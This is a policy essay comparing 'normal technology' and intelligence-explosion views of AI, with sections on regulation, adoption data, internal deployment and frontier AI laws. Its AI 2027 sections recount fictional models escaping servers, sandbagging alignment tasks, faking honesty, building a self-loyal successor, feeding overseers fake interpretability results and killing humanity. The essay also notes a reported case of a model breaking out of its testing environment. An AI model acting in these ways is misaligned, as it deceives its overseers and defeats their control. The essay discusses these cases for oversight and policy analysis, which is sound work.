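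Many doctors, however, already use ChatGPT in clinical decisions, as the AI Futures Project pointed out, and the device rules mostly don't cover this. The FDA's authority over software depends on what the manufacturer intends it for, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because a doctor consults it. Hospitals, professional boards and malpractice courts can still hold the doctor responsible, but they don't test the model beforehand. Strict premarket review of medical products may therefore push some doctors towards tools that nobody has checked for medical use.

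Most of the authorised devices are in radiology (MedTech Dive, 2026). The specialty also shows the risk of inferring job losses from capabilities. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, include a projection that the profession will grow for decades.

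### When regulation speeds adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor give two American examples of regulation speeding up a technology's adoption. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, which helped people trust digital transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements for small drones, whose legal position had been uncertain. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly, and companies found new uses for drones.

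ESIGN removed a doubt about whether a contract would hold up in court, and the drone rules opened a general route to commercial flights that had previously needed individual exemptions. Both made a useful activity plainly legal. They are good evidence that clear permission helps, but they provide little evidence on whether a new duty, such as an audit, would speed adoption by making customers more confident. Drones were also getting cheaper and better at the time, so the rules did not cause all of the growth.

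AI raises similar uncertainties, including who is liable when it causes harm and how chatbots can use journalism. Publishers are wary of AI companies and cannot bargain collectively, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider many of the resulting deals exploitative. They suggest mandatory negotiation supervised by a regulator, which could bring more journalism into AI products and pay for it.

Badly drawn regulatory categories can slow AI adoption. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI in listed areas such as hiring, access to public benefits, and life and health insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that classing a whole domain as high-risk may be a mistake, because tasks within a domain can differ more than domains differ from each other. A hiring department, for example, might use AI to reject candidates or to read the text on a scanned certificate. AI will also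 create tasks that legislators have not foreseen, and existing laws may put them in the wrong category.

The Act partly addresses this criticism by exempting systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people are not exempt. The certificate reader would probably qualify. A company still has to work out whether the exemption covers its system and document its reasoning, which is a small burden for a large employer but a bigger one for a start-up.

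The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed areas and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, while the technical standards for compliance were still unfinished, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. A delay would spare companies from having to comply before the standards are ready, but it would also prolong the kind of uncertainty that the drone rules ended.

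Narayanan and Kapoor object on similar grounds to laws that classify every decision as either automated or not. A bank might let AI approve routine loans, send unusual ones to an employee and audit a sample of the rest. If the law treats this arrangement like a system with no oversight, the bank has less reason to add oversight.

Some evidence from Europe suggests that worries about rules and data hold companies back, though not necessarily because of what the rules require. In *Entreprises françaises*, Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026) used surveys from twelve euro-area countries and found that French firms report markedly lower AI use than their peers, a gap that neither size nor industry explains. French firms also cite concerns about data, privacy and ethics more often. But all twelve countries share the EU's privacy law, so its text cannot explain why France is behind. National enforcement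 or caution among firms might explain it, and clear official guidance could help more with those than a change in the law.

### Paying for what AI needs

In his slides, Narayanan summarizes the rest of the advice as "Promote diffusion, not innovation". This draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread inventions through their economies, and that this ability strongly affects their growth and power. A government that pays only for better models may therefore gain less than one that helps its firms use the models they have.

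Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in "complements", things that become more valuable or necessary as automation increases. They recommend teaching people about AI, training workers, and digitising and publishing government data. Private companies tend to spend too little on these because competitors share the benefit. For example, a firm that trains an employee may lose her to a rival. A more reliable electricity grid would also help, although it would speed up the training of new models as well as their use.

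French firms were less likely than their peers to name a lack of AI skills as a barrier, so training alone would probably not close their adoption gap. This suggests checking which complement to AI is scarce.

Public agencies both fund and use AI. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments that adopt AI too hastily lose trust. Excessive caution is also harmful, because people who cannot understand tax or welfare rules already ask commercial chatbots, and nobody is accountable for those chatbots' mistakes.

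The program would also compensate people who lose from automation. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen safety nets and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. Governments can support both AI adoption and compensation without sharing their whole outlook. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), calls for public support both for adopting AI and for workers who have to change jobs.

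Wide adoption could still leave most of the gains with a few suppliers. In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm agrees with much of the pair's work but faults them for relying on resilience while saying too little about the power of the largest technology companies.

In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that policymakers neglect cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud market. They also design chips, build models and invest in AI companies, sometimes with exclusive agreements. He says that they have put companies they partly own ahead of start-ups when allocating computing power.

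Ramzanali's remedies come from the law of utilities and networks. Interoperability rules would let a customer move its work from one cloud to another without rebuilding it. Non-discrimination rules would stop a provider from serving its own investments first or on better terms. If those failed, structural separation would bar a company from owning both the cloud and the businesses that compete on it. The precedent is the railways. By his account, they controlled 90% of the coal market at the start of the 20th century, so they could favour their own coal over other shippers' coal. States, and then Congress, required the railways to charge non-discriminatory prices.

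In this comparison, chips correspond to coal, but Ramzanali proposes no specific remedy for the chip market. The cloud proposals are more complete and do not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, though their effect on safety does. A rule that gives more developers access to large amounts of compute helps competition on the "AI as normal technology" view, but on intelligence-explosion views it increases the number of places to monitor.

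### How fast AI is spreading

By 2026, many more companies were using AI than were gaining much from it. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, conducted between February and April, about two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Only 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now using AI to improve how a firm works, rather than adopting it. Factories that installed electric motors also gained little until they reorganised, which took decades, but the French firms expect larger gains within three years.

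American evidence is similar. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. They judged that AI's effects on total employment and productivity had been small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had older causes.

Averages can hide larger changes for particular groups. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records covering millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far AI could do their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment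 in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. This pattern makes AI a plausible cause. The gap also persists when the researchers exclude technology firms or account for interest rates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller differences than the ADP data.

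A French study found a similar change using a different method. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative records of hiring and departures with the bank's data on which firms use AI. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. This gap of roughly 21 percentage points narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

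Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Part of the fall in hiring may have occurred because fewer employees left, so firms had fewer posts to fill. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

Both studies suggest that AI has begun to affect who gets hired, faster than the history of electricity would suggest but without mass layoffs. This is a problem for the safety-net plan because unemployment insurance usually covers people who have lost a job, while those most likely to be hurt here are young people who were never hired.

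Data-centre construction is a much weaker indicator of diffusion. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate its effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that imports made up 75% of the extra spending, and found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. He left out any productivity gains from AI, whose signs he calls "debatable and not large". His figures therefore measure the demand created by construction and rising wealth, which would exist for a while even if nobody used the finished data centres.

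The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, comes closer to measuring what AI could do if people adopted it. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for two other leading models.

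This result is some evidence against the 2025 essay's argument that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness because they test what is easy to grade. The index uses whole jobs that clients paid for, and the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. It still measures capability rather than adoption, since clients may hire a person for a project that an agent could complete. Each project also comes with a written brief, so someone has already decided what the client wants. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of work to become a larger part of human jobs.

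None of these figures could confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion. A frontier developer employs too few people to affect national payroll data, and faster research would not show up in GDP. Carollo and colleagues note that AI companies use data centres for research and training as well as for serving customers, so building more of them could greatly speed up research with little visible effect on the economy. The Remote Labor Index shows AI skill growing rapidly, but its freelance projects do not test whether an AI can choose a promising experiment. Evidence on automated research has to come from the companies, as it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

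### Models used only inside an AI company

Sectoral regulation leaves a gap where people who expect an intelligence explosion see the most danger. The FDA gains authority when a company wants to sell a medical device, and an aviation regulator gains it when someone wants to fly. A model that designs training methods for its own developer triggers neither, so it could help build a far more capable successor, or work against its developer's intentions, without any sector's regulator reviewing it. Better funding for those regulators would not close this gap, because they lack the legal authority to act.

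Part of the essay's reply is that benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly determine AI's effects. This argument holds for a model that sits unused on a server, but it is weaker for one deployed inside the company, because that model is already in use. It may write code, run experiments and have access to the company's most valuable systems.

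Narayanan and Kapoor write in "AI as Normal Technology" that when AI enters new areas where its use is highly consequential, "we can and must regulate them". AI research could be such an area. Regulators would then ask the same questions they ask of a hospital, such as what the system has access to, who checks its work and how staff can shut it off. Narayanan's September 2026 proposal to focus regulation on fully closed-loop self-improvement takes a similar approach.

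Someone would still need the legal power to ask developers for information. The essay makes transparency requirements an exception to its preference for regulating use over development, and laws on frontier developers in California, New York and the EU provide some of that power. But sectoral regulation also relies on accidents being visible and mostly local, so that regulators can learn from each one and the company responsible pays for the damage. If a company lost control of a very capable model, or spies stole it, most of the harm could fall on people who were never its customers, and the regulator might have no earlier accident to learn from.

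## AI 2027 and oversight inside AI companies

*AI 2027* describes how a company could lose control of a model that it uses only for its own research, so no sector's regulator would see it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their three co-authors wrote it as a forecast and give their advice on avoiding the disaster in other texts. Much of that advice concerns who should know what is happening inside the company, and how early.

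### The story up to the vote

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research, hoping to stay ahead of its American rivals and DeepCent, a Chinese competitor. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. A year later, Agent-2 triples the pace of that progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break out of the company, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection, so the company decides not to release it. The only people who know everything Agent-2 can do are a small group at OpenBrain, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies, who steal its weights in February 2027.

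In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 automates coding in March. It no longer has to reason in written text, so the staff at OpenBrain, the company that built it, cannot read its reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before they are deployed outside the company, but Agent-3 is used only internally, so British officials learn nothing about it. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version, to the public.

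Agent-4 follows in September and is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at tasks. Outside a few areas that OpenBrain could check, it also rewarded answers that only looked honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 has come to treat the company's rules as an annoyance, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. The evidence against it is indirect. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that read its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 until it understands the problem, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

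In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public hears of Agent-4 for the first time, and allied governments realise they have been seeing obsolete models. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

### A year of progress in a week

By the time of the leak, the research progress multiplier has reached about 50, so OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in 365/50 = 7.3 days. The multiplier would be far higher if research needed only labour, since 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human thinking speed. But OpenBrain does not have enough chips for their experiments. Compute is still growing at its usual rate, so overall progress is about (50 + 1)/2 = 25.5 times as fast as normal, and a year's worth of normal progress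 takes about two weeks.

These figures show why the committee's timing matters. If outside experts took 30 days to review Agent-4, OpenBrain would lose algorithmic progress that would ordinarily take about four years (30/7.3 ≈ 4.1), and half of its lead over DeepCent. By the same measure, a quarterly report to a regulator could be more than 12 years out of date. The real losses might be smaller, because *AI 2027* predicts that OpenBrain will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's basic design. But few companies would volunteer for a 30-day delay while their rivals kept going.

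### The two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings at the committee's vote. The ten members vote 6–4 in both endings, but with opposite results, so two members changing sides would change the outcome.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a majority of the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits its "Spec", the document that sets out how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 slightly, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 and Agent-4, and the company sees little reason to pay more for a weaker model, so Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. Agent-5 shows the committee only reassuring evidence, including results from a fake tool for reading its thoughts. Politicians and generals come to rely on Agent-5's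 advice. By the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to reassess. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work, and the copies contradict one another, which persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down.

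OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then, and it is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. By January 2028, researchers working with it have found a training method that produces an aligned successor. The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead. In November 2027, the President tries to protect what remains by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five American rivals' projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra compute lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again in 2028.

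The two endings of AI 2027 differ in whether OpenBrain stops trusting a model it suspects, lets outsiders examine it, and accepts a weaker model that people can understand. Foreign policy matters less at this stage, since in both endings the United States and China fail to agree on a slowdown in late 2027. Luck matters more, since the slowdown succeeds because researchers solve a hard scientific problem in about three months, and a committee could make the same decisions without getting that result.

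### A forecast with separate advice

*AI 2027* states that it is not a recommendation and that its aim was "predictive accuracy". Its authors think the committee should vote to slow down, but they reject many of the choices that people make in both endings. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, even though each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The authors thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

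In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that AI companies should be more open. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months because it fears a public backlash, faster competition or a forced shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system was trustworthy.

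Kokotajlo also expects the company to bring in the President early, because a president who was already involved would see a whistleblower as a traitor. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy about AI could likewise exclude the people best placed to object while failing to keep the work from the rival. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway.

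### What each measure would interrupt

A requirement to disclose internal capabilities would change the AI 2027 story in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides to keep Agent-2 to itself. Under Kokotajlo's proposal, a company whose models passed certain benchmark scores would have to publish the best results of any model it had, released or not. It would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, so that they could test the models without obtaining the weights. AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* adds that companies should report how much AI speeds up their research, and that government agencies and nonprofits should regularly interview the companies' top researchers.

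With these rules, British officials would have known about Agent-3, and the public would have learned about Agent-4 without a leak. Kokotajlo admits that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but thinks the extra scrutiny is worth it. Better information gives more people a chance to object, but it does not guarantee that a government will choose caution. In AI 2027, when the White House grasps the speed of progress in August 2027, it tightens export controls and concentrates on winning.

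In the next step, OpenBrain relies more and more on Agent-4 before anyone has established whether it is trustworthy. Safety cases are meant to prevent this. A safety case is a detailed argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe. A company could argue that its AI is not working against it, or that the AI could not do lasting damage even if it were. If neither argument was strong enough, the company would not develop or deploy a better model. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their safety cases and keep them up to date.

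At OpenBrain, the safety team has to show that something is wrong, and its evidence is never conclusive. Requiring a safety case would instead make the leadership show that continuing was safe. But safety cases are weakest for the most capable AIs, where they are most needed. In the slowdown ending, AIs write most of the safety case for the first superintelligence, and the human researchers cannot keep up with the work. A regulator would need its own experts, and tests that did not depend on the model under review.

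In the scenario, Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in about 25 pieces from separate servers in less than two hours. The stolen model helps DeepCent stay close behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's narrow lead is the main argument for continuing with Agent-4. *What you can do about AI 2027* lists securing weights and algorithmic secrets as important work.

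The group's publications differ on this. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh accepts that data centres able to resist a hostile state would greatly reduce theft. But he worries that they could also hide an intelligence explosion, because bad security works a little like transparency. He also worries that companies might race harder if they expected to keep what they built. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with the post. Disclosure rules would resolve the worry about secrecy, since the public could learn what a model can do without anyone obtaining its weights.

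Two more measures address a danger that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. In the slowdown ending, some of the people in charge of OpenBrain's models consider taking over the world. They could secretly add instructions to the model specification, or Spec, that made the AIs loyal to them while the AIs still appeared to serve everyone. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the Spec and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request, so that outsiders can look for such additions. Publication helps only if the company trains its model on the published text, and it cannot show whether the training worked, as Agent-4 illustrates.

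Logging executives' use of AI would block the same kind of power grab at a later point, when someone asks an obedient AI for help. The AI Futures Project wants companies to log and monitor every query from the chief executive and the President. In the slowdown ending, members of the Oversight Committee can read the records of one another's conversations with the models. This stops them from plotting against each other or secretly getting campaign advice in the 2028 election. But the records would not protect the public from a plot that all the members supported, so someone outside the committee would also need access to them.

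Whistleblower protection is relevant to two events in the AI 2027 scenario. In May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might talk. In October, a single leak leads to the government oversight that makes a slowdown possible. Kokotajlo wants companies to let their staff criticise safety cases in public without asking permission. The AI Futures Project has also endorsed legal protection for whistleblowers, as have Narayanan and Kapoor.

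If Kokotajlo is right that the President would already be involved, legal protection enforced by the executive branch might do little. Marsh proposes a joint congressional committee, which could help. It would have two years to investigate AI companies and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, with its own expert staff and subpoena power. He argues that existing committees are too large and overburdened. In the AI 2027 scenario, Congress sends subpoenas only after the leak, when Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain's daily work. A committee already in place could request the same documents months earlier, though it would have to know what to ask for. Some laws on frontier developers now also cover internal use, which gives officials other ways to obtain this information.

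### Whether the explosion could stay inside a company

The case for monitoring internal deployment is strongest if a company can reach superintelligence without much contact with the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can, because skills such as driving and medicine depend on data from real roads and hospitals, and people have to collect that data slowly and carefully. On this view, even a company that had automated all its research would have to wait for the data.

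*AI 2027* includes some of these limits. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends billions of dollars on recordings of people doing long tasks. Its models are slow to acquire "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, because feedback is slow and data are scarce. *AI 2027* argues that more capable AIs will need less outside experience. Even the superintelligent Agent-5 has only a few months of practice in most professions, and some people briefly remain better at niche skills, but it compensates by reading everything, reasoning at length and learning faster than any human. When the AIs start designing robots, they still have to experiment in the real world, but good simulations and data from existing robots reduce the amount of experimentation they need.

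This reply is convincing for AI research itself, because most experiments run in a data centre and produce results without waiting for a customer or patient. It is more speculative for politics or factory management, because it depends there on a forecast that AIs will learn much more from each example than they do now. Experiments on automated AI research can test the claim about AI research but provide little evidence about these other fields.

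The disagreement affects oversight less than it might seem, because a company could face the committee's decision even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about everything that comes afterwards. When the committee votes, Agent-4 is far ahead of people mainly at AI research, the skill that depends least on outside data, but it can already sabotage its developer's work and shape its successor.

The objection that AGI may need to learn from real-world data weakens the prediction that a company will develop it in secret. Kokotajlo concedes that a company could not easily hide an AGI that had to learn from millions of interactions with customers. If such data is essential, the company will have to deploy its systems widely before it reaches AGI, and ordinary regulators and the public will be able to watch them.

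### How the forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). *Grading* found that by early 2026, progress on the quantities the scenario had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so it moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

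The average combines very different results. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

AI 2027 did worst on its forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research, which the whole scenario depends on. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The forecasters did not know about this when they wrote the scenario, and AI Futures Project told a reader that the original estimate for early 2025 had been too high. By late 2025 the speed-up had only reached the level they had assumed for early 2025. The low grade therefore reflected a mistaken starting point more than slow growth, as one of them argued in an exchange on Second Thoughts.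 Even so, forecasters who misjudged the current speed-up could also misjudge how large it will be in the future.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They had also begun to forecast from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and assumed that the gain above 1 doubled every five months. He thought that at an uplift of about 20, companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI ones. To reach that point, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

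Taking other evidence into account, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for that milestone, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland also gave a one in ten chance that it would come after October 2070. The three agreed on the data and built the model together, but their medians spanned more than two years.

Lifland and colleagues then changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In November, they calculated that the assessment implied AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They moved their forecast for automated researchers up to 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

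Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of the forecasters' models had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. They mostly blame the model for the surprise, but they could not establish where it had failed. METR's estimate could also be wrong; it has a wide range and concerns only one company. Several simpler extrapolations also point to 2027 or 2028, though some of them rely on Anthropic's own figures and surveys of its staff. The revision is a good reason to have oversight ready by 2027, but a weaker reason to be confident in the date. Regular reports to a regulator would still be useful at a 1.7-fold pace, when a year of ordinary progress takes about seven months, but not at the pace the scenario describes for September 2027.

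*AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 its authors judged that the top American companies were within two months of one another. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) accordingly gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors that are only a month behind. A single 30-day review by one company's committee could then use up that company's whole lead. This makes it harder for policy to rely on the caution of whoever is ahead. Under the authors' 2026 plan, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that would apply to companies in both countries.

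## Laws on frontier developers in California, New York, the EU and Washington

A law can impose the same duties on every frontier developer, so that none gains a lead by skipping a safety review. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first such American law, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

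In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission released in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter, which concerns only the most capable models. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

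The US Congress has passed no comparable law. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, has been before the House since July 2026. In October Politico published a weaker draft that Anthropic had been circulating.

### Three sets of rules compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
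| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Any signatory with such a model |
| What they publish | A safety framework, updated yearly, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk; full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
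| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | Similar summaries to a new state office | Risk assessment begins before release, but the main report is due at release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

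The California, New York and EU laws all use training compute to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models would fall below the threshold in both states. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers many more models. The California Legislature conceded in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also become dangerous and require another law.

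The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a start-up that raised billions of dollars, spent it all on automated AI research and sold nothing would escape the fullest duties in both states. On the intelligence-explosion view, such a start-up could be as dangerous as a company with millions of customers.

Both states' laws cover internal use, where people who expect an intelligence explosion see the most danger. In California, a large developer's framework has to explain how it assesses the risks of using a model internally, and the company sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it designs those assessments itself. The EU's Code is more detailed about what to test. It also calls for signatories to protect the weights of unreleased models, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. The main document it requires, the Model Report,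 is due before a model goes on the market, so a company that kept a model purely for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, might never have to submit one.

The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million American fine is 0.005% of revenue, while a 3% EU fine is $600 million. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing assessment could treat the American fine as a minor expense, though it would also risk a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

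### Provisions that both programs support

The main purpose of both state laws is transparency, which is also a goal of both programs. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law therefore produced less new information than it otherwise would have, but companies now face legal risk if they abandon their published frameworks.

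Both programs also favour protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks, and the Code calls on signatories not to retaliate against workers who report concerns about such risks to the authorities. New York's final law dropped the whistleblower protection and outside audit requirement that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 doesn't require audits either. The Code calls for independent outside evaluation, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

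A provision can evidently be dropped from a bill even when two groups of researchers agree on it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to the New York bill to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

Legislators also removed provisions on which the programs disagree. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, and the original text of New York's bill would both have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither state's current law forbids releasing a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

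New York kept some room to strengthen its law. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and large developers will pay for the office that does the work. Supporters of the resilience program favor this kind of agency, with its own budget and experts. The agency could also respond to faster AI progress without waiting for a new statute.

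### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

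The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents and publish a report with each new model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need continuing assessment by an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. Counting spending helps cover start-ups that sell little, but a company with no revenue would still be in the lowest tier.

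The auditor would check whether a company has kept to its own framework, while the licensed evaluator would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, for internal use as well as release. The evaluator would report at least every six months. This evaluation resembles Kokotajlo's proposal for safety cases, with an outsider to judge them.

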